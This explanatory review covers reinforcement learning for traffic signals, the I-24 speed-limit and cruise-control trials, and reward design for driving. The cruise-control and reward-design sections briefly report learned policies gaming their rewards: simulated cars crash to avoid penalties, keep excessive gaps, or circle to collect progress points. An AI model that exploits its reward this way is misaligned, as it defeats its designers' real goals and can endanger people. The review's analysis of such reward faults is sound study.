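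Song, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors*, compared these arrangements on a simulated main road with three junctions, where all traffic goes straight on. Every 17 seconds, each signal either kept its phase or switched, with two seconds of amber. The researchers used PPO to train one controller for the whole road, three separate controllers and one shared policy, all at a single level of demand, 700 vehicles an hour from each direction.

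They then tested many other combinations of demand on the main road and side roads, and recorded the combinations under which queues stayed stable, which they call the capacity region. All three learned versions kept queues stable over a substantially larger region than max-pressure, which performed poorly in heavy traffic on the main road.

This result may not contradict Varaiya's theorem, because the basic max-pressure formula ignores the time that the simulated signals lose at every change. A signal that switched at every decision would spend 12 per cent of its time on amber. Song and colleagues point instead to the road layout, in which main-road cars pass three signals and side-road cars only one. Whatever the cause, the theorem's guarantee did not hold in a fairly simple simulation with realistic signal changes.

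Among the learned versions, the single controller for the whole road gave the shortest travel times, with the separate controllers only slightly behind. The shared policy did worse as main-road traffic increased, since the middle junction needs different behaviour from the two at the ends, but the researchers could copy it to a road with 13 junctions without retraining. With junctions 700 metres apart and main-road traffic in one direction only, 57 per cent of main-road cars passed all 13 signals without stopping. About 93 per cent passed a single junction without stopping, so if the signals were independent, only about 39 per cent would pass all 13 that way. The controllers therefore showed some coordination without exchanging information, probably because each one responds to the groups of cars released by the one before. This result comes from one spacing of junctions on a road with no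 turning traffic.

### Unfamiliar patterns of demand

Stable queues are a minimum requirement, but drivers also care about delay. Kwesiga and colleagues ran the strictest of these tests on unfamiliar demand. They simulated one four-way junction and trained one controller on a single demand pattern, A, and another on three patterns, A, B and C. They compared both with actuated control, whose settings they optimised separately for each test pattern. The actuated signal was therefore tuned to traffic that the learned controllers had not been trained on.

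On pattern A, the controller trained only on that pattern reduced average delay by 11 to 30 per cent, depending on the movement. Pattern D differed most from A, and much of the difference was in traffic from the east-west road. On D, the same controller delayed eastbound traffic more than actuated control did, both for vehicles going straight and for those turning left. On pattern E, which was more like A, it beat actuated control on most movements.

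The controller trained on three patterns also did better than actuated control on most movements under D, but not on two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour. The researchers explain that a reward based on total delay gives small streams little priority, which also bears on whose interests a policy serves. Their claim that this controller "consistently" beat actuated control overlooks those two left turns. Pattern D was also closer to B than to A, so the second controller had trained on more similar traffic.

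Alsaqabi's study simulates a real junction on Kuwait's Second Ring Road, using vehicle counts from that junction. The study trained the controller on an average-day traffic pattern, then tested it under three kinds of change without retraining. The table gives the average delay in seconds per vehicle.

| Test | Fixed-time | Actuated | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal weekday | 50.7 | 41.5 | 27.2 |
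| Traffic 15% lower | 43.3 | 35.8 | 26.3 |
| Traffic 15% higher | 52.1 | 46.8 | 29.4 |
| Friday, after weekday training | 44.5 | 34.7 | 25.9 |
| Saturday, after weekday training | 48.6 | 40.2 | 26.6 |

The learned controller performed best in every test, but the actuated baseline was weaker than the one Kwesiga and colleagues used. The baseline's green time rose in proportion to the queue, from 15 seconds with no cars waiting to a maximum of 60 seconds with 50, whereas a real actuated signal keeps checking for arriving vehicles during the green. The simulation also assumed identical cars, drivers who never run a red light and turning proportions that nobody had checked against the site. The weekend and 15 per cent tests reasonably represent ordinary variation, but a closed road or a failed sensor would be a larger change.

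Pei and colleagues tried to prepare signal controllers for bad conditions. They started with a shared policy trained on evenly spread traffic in a simulated 3 × 3 grid, with distances between junctions taken from central Athens. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to maximize total waiting time by mixing eight demand patterns every ten minutes, one recorded in Athens and seven synthetic. Finally, they froze the adversary and kept training the signal policy on the traffic it generated.

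Extra training with an adversary reduced average queues under every pattern. In the worst case for each controller, the queue fell from 105 vehicles to 51. On a pattern based on Sioux Falls, which neither controller had encountered in training, it fell from 66 to 38. The gain is large, but the comparison is only with the same policy before the extra training, when it had trained on just one pattern of demand. Without a controller trained on a random mix of the eight patterns, it is impossible to tell whether the adversary helped or variety alone would have been enough. The researchers also did not compare either policy with fixed-time, actuated or max-pressure control.

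### Blocked lanes

A crash or a broken-down lorry changes traffic more abruptly than a busy weekend does. Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) built T-REX to simulate such events in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*. The simulator blocks randomly chosen lanes for varying lengths of time. Simulated drivers may learn of a blockage from the radio, road signs, an app or their own observation, and some then change route. Those who pass it slow to about 8 km/h.

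The researchers tested four learned methods:

- independent deep Q-learning, with a separate controller at each junction;
- independent PPO, also with separate controllers;
- MPLight, which shares one policy among the junctions and uses pressure in both its observations and its reward;
- FMA2C, in which regional "managers" set goals for the controllers at individual junctions.

They compared these with four simple methods: fixed-time, max-pressure, a greedy rule that gives green to the phase with the most approaching vehicles, and a random choice of phase. The table leaves out the random method and shows average travel times in seconds, first in normal traffic and then with two incidents an hour. The last column gives the best result among the four learned methods in each case.

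| Network | Fixed-time | Max-pressure | Greedy | Best learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grid, 16 junctions | 205 → 214 | 160 → 182 | 145 → 161 | 146 → 187 |
| Cologne corridor, 3 junctions | 76 → 117 | 129 → 190 | 135 → 158 | 88 → 127 |
| Cologne region, 8 junctions | 115 → 129 | 92 → 108 | 85 → 93 | 86 → 102 |
| Ingolstadt region, 21 junctions | 295 → 309 | 551 → 551 | 302 → 334 | 243 → 263 |

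The existing fixed plan beat all four learned methods on the Cologne corridor, with or without incidents. On the grid and in the Cologne region, the greedy rule matched or slightly beat the learned methods in normal traffic and clearly beat them when lanes were blocked. Learning helped on Ingolstadt, the largest and least regular network, where independent Q-learning cut travel times during incidents by 15 per cent compared with fixed timings.

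These figures overstate how well the learned methods perform, because they come from the best stretch of each training run. Max-pressure is also an unreliable baseline here, because in Ingolstadt it did far worse than a controller that chose phases at random, which took 327 seconds in normal traffic. A study that compared its learned controller only with max-pressure on that network would have reported a very large improvement.

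In many cases, policies trained in normal traffic handled incidents better than policies trained with incidents. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the policies trained with incidents overfitted to the particular blockages they met. This seems to conflict with the other studies, where varied training helped. One possible explanation is that a new pattern of demand shows up in the lane counts the controller already reads, but its sensors cannot tell a blocked lane ahead from an ordinary queue. Nguyen and colleagues call for methods that explicitly account for incidents.

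Letting controllers keep learning after an incident starts is not an easy remedy either. When the researchers did this with trained controllers on the version of the grid with incidents, travel time for independent Q-learning jumped from about 150 seconds to nearly 400 before gradually recovering. In Ingolstadt, FMA2C adapted well and settled at about 303 seconds. The paper compares this with 334 for the greedy rule, but the fixed plan was almost as good, at 309. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that current methods are not ready for reliable use on real roads.

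### Trials at physical junctions

The best-documented RL trial took place in Lemgo, a medium-sized town in north-west Germany. The KI4LSA project ran from early 2020 to August 2022, with about €1.2 million from the federal transport ministry. *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Müller, Rangras and colleagues, 2021) describes LemgoRL, the project's training environment, which models a real junction in SUMO and includes a logic unit that enforces the legal and safety rules.

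The junction has four streets and four pedestrian crossings, and the controller chooses among eight phases. The learned policy proposes a phase, and the logic unit handles the required times, including the time people need to finish crossing. Traffic engineers wrote this unit in the software they use for ordinary signals. Müller (2025) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning*, that building this safety layer more deeply into the learning algorithm made training faster and improved the results.

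For the live test, the team mounted cameras and radar on the signal masts and put a computer in the roadside cabinet. Vehicles' travel times fell by about 10 per cent on average, according to *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022), Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's closing press release. The release also mentions 15 to 20 per cent less noise and pollution, but those figures come from simulation. It doesn't give the live test's duration, a margin of error or a description of the control that the system replaced. Team members who observed the junction noticed shorter phases in light traffic and found this more pleasant because there was less pointless waiting.

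In Britain, the company VivaCity has tested RL in Greater Manchester, first at a few junctions and later along a corridor on the border between Manchester and Salford. In Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, VivaCity, the system's vendor, reports that its controller cut average waiting by 45 per cent compared with existing British control methods in a simulation of six junctions. It also reports early results from the road, where journey times on key routes were 30 per cent shorter while the system was in control. Elsewhere, VivaCity gives an average reduction of 23 per cent in journey times through a junction.

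A pilot in Cambridge made a tougher comparison, testing VivaCity's system against MOVA, a well-established British system that adjusts green times at individual junctions. Engineers had recently recalibrated MOVA, and VivaCity says an outside evaluator made the comparison. According to Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local-government digital programme, VivaCity's chief executive described journey times for motor traffic as "similar" under the two systems. He said the main gain was better detection of pedestrians and cyclists, which could allow signals to give them priority. That gain comes from the sensors, which a conventional controller could also use.

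Results from different sites are hard to compare, but reinforcement learning plausibly improves more on an old signal plan than on a well-tuned adaptive system, which leaves little room for improvement.

The two groups also disagree about who came first. In Fraunhofer's *Traffic lights controlled using artificial intelligence*, from early 2022, Müller calls his team the first in the world to test deep RL for traffic lights under real conditions. VivaCity's account of continuous RL control on a Manchester corridor predates its planned product launch in early 2022.

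### Why most controllers stay in simulation

The white paper from Lemgo lists several obstacles to deployment. The project team talked to Bielefeld, Gütersloh, Neuss, Rheine and Soest about adopting the system. Each new site would need cameras on every mast, a computer with a graphics processor and probably an extra cabinet. In Lemgo, the engineers could not lay new cables, so they powered the cameras through spare signal wires. Because of the costs, the trial covered a single junction instead of the planned street with ten signals.

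The layout of the Lemgo junction strongly affected what the network learned, so the project team expects every junction to need its own simulation and training. Song and colleagues' shared policy suggests that this may not always be necessary, but they tested it only on idealised roads with junctions of the same shape. The Lemgo controller also responds well only to situations it has learned. The team recommends retraining it as traffic changes, but had developed no way to do this other than repeating the whole process.

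Approval is another barrier. In Germany, engineers normally show that a signal program complies with technical guidelines before an authority approves it. The project did not settle whether authorities should treat a neural network like a conventional program, and it found many of them unprepared to judge one. Towns also lack staff with the necessary skills. The benefit is limited too, because no controller can raise a junction's maximum capacity. Better timing helps less as traffic approaches that limit, which is often when drivers complain most.

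The towns also wanted to support walking, cycling and public transport, while the Lemgo controller focused on waiting times and queues for motor vehicles. A town could therefore reasonably decline such a system even if it worked as designed.

Researchers have made more progress on the sim-to-real gap. *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control* (2023) applies two techniques to the simulated Lemgo junction. Domain randomisation varies the simulator's settings during training, so that conditions on the real street are more likely to fall within the range covered in training. Meta-learning trains a policy to adapt quickly to new conditions. Both techniques address differences in how vehicles behave, but not the cost of cameras or the need for a permit.

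Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's next project, *KISLEK*, was scheduled to run from June 2024 to December 2025 and aimed to control several connected junctions on a busy street in central Bremerhaven. The plan was to return to simulation, evaluating the controller and its safety unit in a realistic model with real traffic data. Learned control has gone further on motorways. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports six months of live operation on a highway near Nashville, Tennessee.

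## What happened when learned controllers ran on a real highway?

Learned controllers have run twice on Interstate 24 south-east of Nashville, Tennessee, which carries about 160,000 vehicles a day. Both were used mainly to address stop-and-go traffic. In a week-long trial in November 2022, researchers sent 100 cars into the morning rush hour with a learned policy adjusting their cruise control. On 8 March 2024, the state's transport department put a learned policy in charge of the speed limits on 67 overhead gantries along 17 miles (27 km) of the same road. This public system was still running a year later.

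### Stop-and-go waves

Dense traffic can jam even when nothing blocks the road. A driver brakes slightly, the driver behind reacts late and brakes harder, and a driver further back stops. Cars then leave the front of the jam while others join the back, so the jam moves backwards along the road like a wave.

*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes a test with 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres round, with no junctions. In one experiment, a wave was present 93 seconds after the start. The researchers then switched one car to automatic speed control, and the wave faded. It came back when that car returned to human driving, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023). *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports that the controlled car cut speed variance by 50 to 80 per cent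 and fuel use by 20 to 40 per cent in these experiments.

Traffic waves on I-24 can change a car's speed by more than 50 mph, which makes severe rear-end collisions possible. A variable speed limit can warn drivers before they reach the back of a wave, or slow enough of them for the wave to dissolve. The speed limits shown on the Nashville gantries mainly serve as warnings.

### A policy for the gantries

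Tennessee switched on the signs in June 2023 with hand-written rules, and replaced those with the learned policy nine months later. Each gantry has its own controller, and all the controllers run copies of one network. Every 30 seconds, a controller receives five numbers:

- the average traffic speed at a radar sensor near its gantry, usually just past it;
- the occupancy there, meaning the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor;
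- the speed and the occupancy at the sensor of the next gantry upstream;
- the limit just chosen for the next gantry downstream.

The gantries therefore set their speed limits in sequence, starting with the last gantry drivers reach. Each sets a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for all lanes.

The reward has three terms. The adaptability term penalises high speed limits in congested traffic. The safety term rewards limits that step down smoothly before the back of a queue. The mobility term rewards high limits when traffic allows them. Without this term, a policy could probably score well on the other two by posting 30 mph everywhere.

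Zhang and colleagues trained eight controllers on a simulated seven-mile stretch with a busy slip road. Traffic was heavy enough in the first hour to build a queue, and they halved the main flow in the second hour so that the queue could clear. They assumed that only 5 per cent of drivers would obey the limits, because they expected low compliance on the real road. The limits affect somewhat more than 5 per cent of drivers, since a car that obeys also slows the drivers behind it.

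The researchers then ran the trained policy, unchanged, on a simulated 17-mile road with 34 gantries. *MARVEL* (Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues, 2023) reports that the policy improved safety by 63.4 per cent compared with no control, and mobility by 58.6 per cent compared with the rule-based system. Next, the policy processed live radar data for weeks without controlling the signs. It then began controlling them without being retrained on real traffic.

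The design probably made this step easier than it would be for a car. The policy needs only five numbers, which ordinary roadside sensors can supply, and it chooses among five speed limits. Low compliance also helps, because errors in how the simulator models drivers' responses matter less when few drivers respond. But low compliance also means the signs can do little to change the traffic.

### Four added rules

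A trained policy can still post speed limits that break road-sign standards or confuse drivers, so the engineers placed four fixed rules between the network and the signs. These rules are a simple case of the safety filters discussed later.

1. *Masking.* The US manual for road signs allows a drop of at most 10 mph between successive signs that warn of slower traffic. Before each choice, software removes every limit more than 10 mph above the one at the next gantry downstream. Limits may rise by any amount once the traffic speeds up again.
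2. *Speed matching.* If the policy picks 30 mph, the software replaces this with the actual traffic speed, rounded up to the next multiple of ten, but stays within 10 mph of the next gantry's limit. If the policy picks 70 on a crowded stretch, the software also substitutes the rounded speed.
3. *Segment maximum.* Some stretches have a permanent maximum of 55 or 65 mph, and operators can set a temporary one for roadworks. The software lowers any limit above the maximum.
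4. *Debounce.* A single gantry must not show a higher limit than both its neighbours, as in 30, 60, 50. The software lowers the middle limit to the higher of its two neighbours, here 50.

All four rules are needed for this invented row of gantries. Drivers pass the gantries in order from A to F. The queue is at E, and F is beyond it in a 55 mph zone. All figures are in mph.

| Gantry | Traffic speed | Choice with no rules | After masking | After speed matching | After segment maximum | Posted, after debounce |
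|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 58 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| C | 47 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 46 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| E | 22 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| F | 54 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 55 | 55 |

The software works backwards from F, which drops to 55 because of its zone. Because E shows 30, D can show no more than 40, so masking removes its choice of 60. At C the policy picks 30, but traffic is moving at 47, so speed matching raises the limit to 50. B's limit of 60 is higher than those at A and C, so debounce lowers it to 50. Without the rules, drivers would have passed limits of 40, 60, 30, 60, 30 and 70. With them, the limits step down from 50 to 30 as drivers approach the queue.

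### Limits that drivers can understand

The speed-matching rule came from the traffic management centre, whose operators wanted to be able to explain the limits to motorists. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule excludes "more exotic wave dissipation designs". To dissolve a wave, the signs must slow drivers well before they reach it, so that fewer cars join the back than leave the front. A driver doing 65 on an open road would then see a limit of 40 with no visible reason.

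On 14 km of the Dutch A12, a formula-based method called SPECIALIST resolved nearly 80 per cent of traffic waves when it was active. *Joint Dynamic Lane Reversal and Variable Speed Limit Control* (2026) notes that it was less effective on other kinds of congestion.

The requirement to match traffic speeds may leave avoidable delay in place. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) models a 5.6 km stretch of the Nashville corridor over eight congested days. In the model, optimal speed limits would have removed 1,234 of the 2,107 vehicle-hours of delay (58.5 per cent), saving 0.5 to 2 minutes per vehicle. The daily reduction ranged from 17 to 89 per cent.

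This is a potential result, not a forecast. It depends on drivers obeying the limits, and the designers in Nashville planned for very few doing so. Limits that drivers see no reason for could also teach them to ignore the signs when there is a queue ahead. While compliance is low, posting limits that drivers can understand probably loses little.

### Six months of operation

The system made 34,032,683 decisions between 8 March and 8 September 2024. Zhang and colleagues counted how often the sign showed the policy's choice unchanged by speed matching, the segment maximum or debounce.

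| Direction and time | Gantries with the standard 70 mph maximum | All gantries |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 98.4% | 81.3% |
| Westbound, peak hours | 93.0% | 78.4% |
| Eastbound, all day | 97.6% | 87.4% |
| Eastbound, peak hours | 86.5% | 84.4% |

The gap between the two columns is mostly harmless. The network learned as if every gantry had the same maximum, so in light traffic it picks 70 mph on the 55 and 65 mph stretches, and the software corrects it. The all-day figures also include many quiet hours when the right choice is the maximum. In the eastbound peak, when the decisions are harder, speed matching changed about one choice in eight. These percentages exclude masking, which happens before the policy chooses.

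CPS-VO's anniversary notice, *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, calls the 98 per cent figure "effectiveness". The figure measures how often the rules left the policy's choice unchanged, not how much the signs helped traffic.

The comparison of warnings is better evidence of the policy's quality. A four-mile stretch of the road has 276 cameras that track individual vehicles. Zhang and colleagues used the tracks to simulate cars passing seven gantries on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. If a car dropped below 30 mph between two gantries, the first gantry should have shown 30 when the car passed it. Under the learned policy, it did so 88.6 per cent of the time. Under the old rules, which ran in parallel on the same radar data without controlling the signs, it would have done so 74.4 per cent of the time. False warnings, where a sign showed 30 but the car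 never went below 40 before the next gantry, were about equally rare, at 1.6 and 1.7 per cent.

In the same experiment, the policy's success rate was 98.0 per cent when judged by the radar data it uses, almost ten points higher than when judged by the cameras. The radar feed is an average over 90 seconds, so short, sharp slowdowns don't show up in it, whereas a simulator supplies exact speeds immediately. When the researchers gave the policy camera data instead, correct warnings rose to 94.0 per cent without any change to the network. Better sensors would therefore close about half of the remaining gap.

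To measure response times, the researchers marked 546 unusual jams by hand on plots of the radar data from January to June 2024. Many came from crashes or breakdowns. On average, the policy lowered its limits less than a minute after a jam started, compared with 2.15 minutes for the old rules. The traffic management centre's records began more than nine minutes after the start. Some of its staff now check the cameras when the signs change unexpectedly. These delays exclude the time the radar takes to register a jam, because the start times come from the radar data.

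### Did crashes fall?

Zhang and colleagues state in their abstract that the speed-limit system cut the crash rate by 26 per cent. They compared the year before the signs went live on 20 June 2023 with the year after, and grouped the crashes by what the nearest sign was showing. For the earlier year, when there were no signs, they ran that year's radar records through the algorithm to work out what the signs would have shown.

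| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit lowered | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Normal maximum showing | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The 26 per cent appears to be the sum of the 14 per cent fall and the 12 per cent rise. The reasoning is that the 12 per cent rise indicates what would have happened everywhere without the system, because a sign showing the normal maximum cannot prevent a crash. That may be right, but the total number of crashes barely changed, and since traffic grew by 6.6 per cent, crashes per vehicle fell by about 5 or 6 per cent.

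The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the learned policy, which controlled the signs for only the last 104 days of the "after" year. Hand-written rules controlled them for the rest of that year, so the 26 per cent figure comes from comparing having no signs with having signs that mostly followed those rules.

The split between the two groups is also uncertain. If the reconstruction for the earlier year classed some crashes as "limit lowered" that the live system would have classed as "normal maximum", the first group would shrink and the second would grow while the total stayed the same, which is the pattern in the table. A drop from about 221 to 190 crashes a year is only about one and a half times the usual random variation in such counts.

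Secondary crashes, which result from an earlier incident, fell from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, and early warnings should help most with this kind of crash. But the drop comes from the same mixed year, so it is stronger evidence for the signs in general than for the learned policy. Zhang and colleagues call the crash results preliminary.

The anniversary notice covers 70 million decisions and 55 million trips, and it gives the 14 and 12 per cent figures separately instead of the 26 per cent figure. It still doesn't compare crashes under the learned policy with crashes under the old rules. Engineers could make that comparison by alternating the two from week to week, since both run on the same gantries.

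### The trial with 100 cars

The 2022 trial was part of CIRCLES, a research project that aimed to make motorway traffic at least 10 per cent more energy-efficient, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025). The trial was meant to reproduce the ring-track result on an open road, where the controlled cars would make up only about 1 to 3 per cent of traffic. The team recruited 170 drivers, who steered 100 Nissan Rogues along I-24 in the mornings while software adjusted the cruise control.

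Jang and colleagues trained the controller with PPO in a one-lane simulator. The first vehicle replayed a recorded drive on I-24. A controlled car came next, followed by 24 simulated human drivers whose settings made small disturbances grow into waves.

The earliest reward penalised only the controlled car's fuel use and acceleration, and simulated cars crashed to avoid further penalties or left huge gaps. Penalising gaps that were too small or too large did not stop the crashes. Training improved when the reward counted the fuel use of all 25 cars, because the controlled car then benefited from smoothing the traffic behind it. The controlled car still kept the largest gap the rules allowed, so the researchers added a small penalty for distance. Jang and colleagues point out that a car that minimised energy use without such terms would stop.

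These early versions set the car's acceleration directly. The deployed version chose the maximum speed on the car's adaptive cruise control and one of three following gaps of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds. The controller did not receive the distance to the car ahead. This design reduced its control over traffic but let the team equip nearly 100 ordinary cars and left collision avoidance to the manufacturer's system.

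A central server also supplied target speeds for the road ahead, based on commercial traffic data about three minutes old. One policy drove well in slow traffic but slowed free-flowing traffic from 72 to 52 mph in simulation, so a second policy took over above 60 mph.

The speed setting was limited first to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and then to between 20 and 73 mph. A car averaging 40 mph could therefore receive a setting from 25 to 45 mph, whatever the network output. The team added the first limit after feedback from drivers, to make the ride smoother.

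Most of the week's problems came from the software around the learned controller. On Monday, when five cars tested the policy, the cruise control was slow to respond and the server sent only default speeds. Rain kept the main fleet off the road on Tuesday. On Wednesday, some cars misjudged their direction of travel and the server failed for about ten minutes. On Thursday, the server responded slowly or not at all. On Friday, all 100 cars ran the learned controller, and the team recorded no faults.

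### The measured effect on traffic

The roadside cameras tracked about 600,000 vehicle paths each morning. Jang and colleagues could not observe the same mornings without the controlled cars, and traffic varies too much from day to day for a simple comparison. The main fleet was absent on Tuesday, but it also rained that day. The researchers therefore used data from Wednesday to Friday, between 7 and 9 am, and compared vehicles on the same morning by their distance behind the nearest active controlled car.

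Vehicles closer behind a controlled car had steadier speeds and lower modelled fuel consumption. In slow traffic on Friday, a combined measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 29 per cent lower within 300 metres of a controlled car (10.2) than between 300 and 600 metres (14.4). Successful smoothing would produce this pattern, but the analysis cannot rule out that the controlled cars spent more time in calmer stretches, or that traffic further away was different for other reasons.

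Another weakness of the fuel result is that the researchers compared fuel use at each instant, and cars close behind a controlled car also drove more slowly. A car that burns 10 per cent less fuel per second but goes 15 per cent slower uses about 6 per cent more fuel per mile. The lower consumption behind the controlled cars is therefore not yet evidence of a saving over a whole trip.

The paper's 9 per cent energy gain comes from simulation, with 4 per cent of cars under control. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a gain of over 15 per cent with the same share of controlled cars, again in simulation and on recorded drives with many waves. The gain depends heavily on the traffic. In the team's own tests, the deployed policy raised average fuel economy from 37.9 to between 46 and 49 miles per gallon in a strong wave. At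 a bottleneck it raised fuel economy only from 33.6 to 34.6, and in free-flowing traffic it made no difference.

Most versions of a hand-designed controller called Microaccel did slightly better than the learned policy at the simulated bottleneck, at 35.0 to 35.3 miles per gallon, and worse in the wave, at about 42. The project also ran controllers that did not use learning in the road tests that week. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes one that ran in a single car. Even a clear reduction in waves would not have shown whether the cars needed a learned policy.

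## Why is it hard to write a reward for good driving?

A reward for driving has to turn everything people want from a trip into one number, and engineers have no agreed way to check that the number is right. For example, the team behind the Nashville cruise-control trial found that its early rewards led simulated cars to crash, because a crash ended further penalties. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for such faults in 19 papers on RL for driving. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the study in 2023, and later reviews of driving rewards build on it.

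### Many wishes, one number

According to Knox and colleagues, a good trip reaches the destination quickly, legally and without collisions. Fuel use, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on people outside the car also count. A designer has to measure all of these and combine them into a reward. That reward should also suit passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and residents, whose interests can conflict and whose driving customs vary by region.

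Even progress towards the destination is awkward to measure. If the reward is the share of the route completed, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same, on average, as one that cancels half its trips before setting off and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second taxi for their own commutes.

Combining the attributes is harder still because they come in different units. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and none of these converts readily into fuel or comfort. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every attribute in money, so that designers can add them without inventing weights. Some prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which lets officials put a price on a small reduction in the risk of death. In 2021, Knox and colleagues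 knew of nobody who had trained a driving policy with a reward expressed in money.

Designers usually judge a reward by training a policy on it and watching how the car drives. If the car drives badly, they adjust the reward and train again. But bad driving can come from a bad reward or from unfinished training, and designers can't tell which by watching the car.

### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues therefore wrote eight checks, most of which need no trained policy.

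| Check | Question for the designer | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of an outcome? | Extra points for staying in the lane centre |
| 2. Preference order | Does the reward rank trips as people would? | A crash halfway scores more than staying parked |
| 3. Indifference point | At what crash rate does driving score the same as staying parked? | One crash every few kilometres |
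| 4. Loopholes | Does some bad behaviour of the trained policy earn extra reward? | Driving in circles to collect progress points again and again |
| 5. Missing attributes | Does the reward leave out something people care about? | No term for comfort, so harsh braking costs nothing |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Do two terms count the same outcome? | A collision penalty and a repair bill both count damage to the car |
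| 7. Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until one algorithm drove well? | Weights that suit only that algorithm |
| 8. Incomplete description | Does the paper give the full reward, the discount factor, the length of a step and the conditions that end a trip? | Nobody else can work out what the reward favours |

Failing any of the first four means that the reward has a fault. Failing any of the others is a warning.

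The 19 papers date from 2017 to 2020, so the results describe past practice. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers closely, mostly by writing to the researchers. All eight teams that described how they designed their reward had used trial and error. This can fit the reward to one algorithm and one length of training, which then biases any comparison with other algorithms. Trial and error is harmless when designers change the reward only to reflect something new they have learned about what they want from the car.

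Only one of the ten papers gave a complete description. Another measured time in simulator frames, and its first author could not say how many seconds a frame lasted.

### Paying for good habits

Reward shaping adds reward for behaviour that designers expect to help, such as keeping to the lane centre. Designers are tempted to use it because a policy that starts at random almost never reaches the destination, so a reward for arriving teaches it very little. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers, and arguably in two more. The shaping included rewards for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead and having the indicator on.

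A reward can encode driving habits that are usually good but sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes also applies to a driver who moves over to avoid a swerving car. In one paper on a racing game, the researchers acknowledged that their cars missed the best line through the track partly because the reward favored staying in the middle.

Longer training can make this worse, because the policy gets better at collecting the shaping reward at the expense of good driving. Genuine goals, such as saving fuel and avoiding a crash, sometimes conflict too. But if the weights are right, trading some of one for more of the other makes the trip better overall.

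Some kinds of shaping are provably harmless. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that a designer can give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add this to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the discount factor γ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the destination in kilometres. A car that gets 1 km closer gains a point, and it loses that point if it drives back. Driving in a full circle therefore adds nothing in total, whereas a reward for forward movement would add points on every lap. The best policy is the same with or without the extra term.

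Knox and colleagues closely studied ten papers. Eight used reward shaping, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed a guarantee of this kind.

### Can a crash score more than staying parked?

Two of Knox and colleagues' checks on reward functions need only arithmetic. They compare three trips: one reaches its destination, one goes well until the car crashes halfway, and in one the car never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would rank the completed trip first and the crash last.

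A hypothetical reward for a 10 km trip gives 1 point per kilometre and 10 points on arrival, so a completed trip scores 20. If the collision penalty is 3, a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores 5 − 3 = 2, which is more than the 0 for staying parked.

This calculation was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher than staying parked. One of these, for motorway driving, awarded up to 1 point per step for speed and deducted 10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed offset the penalty for a crash.

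Raising the penalty to 50 puts the invented reward's ranking right, because the crash now scores −45. The next step is to find the crash rate at which driving is worth no more than staying parked. If a share p of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash halfway, that happens when

20p − 45(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 45/65, or 2.25 successful trips for every crash. Those trips cover 22.5 km and the failed one adds 5 km, so under this reward a car that crashes once every 27.5 km scores the same as a parked one, and a car that crashes less often scores better.

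For penalties above 5, the indifference point of this reward, in km per crash, is half the penalty plus 2.5. Raising it to 800,000 km per crash, close to the police-reported rate for drivers in the United States, would take a penalty of about 1.6 million, or 80,000 times the reward for a perfect trip.

Knox and colleagues compared the nine rewards with a rough estimate of how often drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans crash. None required safer driving than that. The strictest deducted 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a collision at v metres per second, yet it still scored driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. One of the nine was the reward for the racing game, so road standards are not a fair test of it.

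The indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and parking earn equal reward, does not predict how a trained policy will drive, because avoiding a crash still earns more reward than having one. In the simple self-play reward that Cornelisse and colleagues used in 2025, the penalty for a collision was smaller than the reward for arriving. If a collision ends the trip, driving under this reward scores better than parking even when half of all trips end in a crash. The policy trained on it still seldom crashed.

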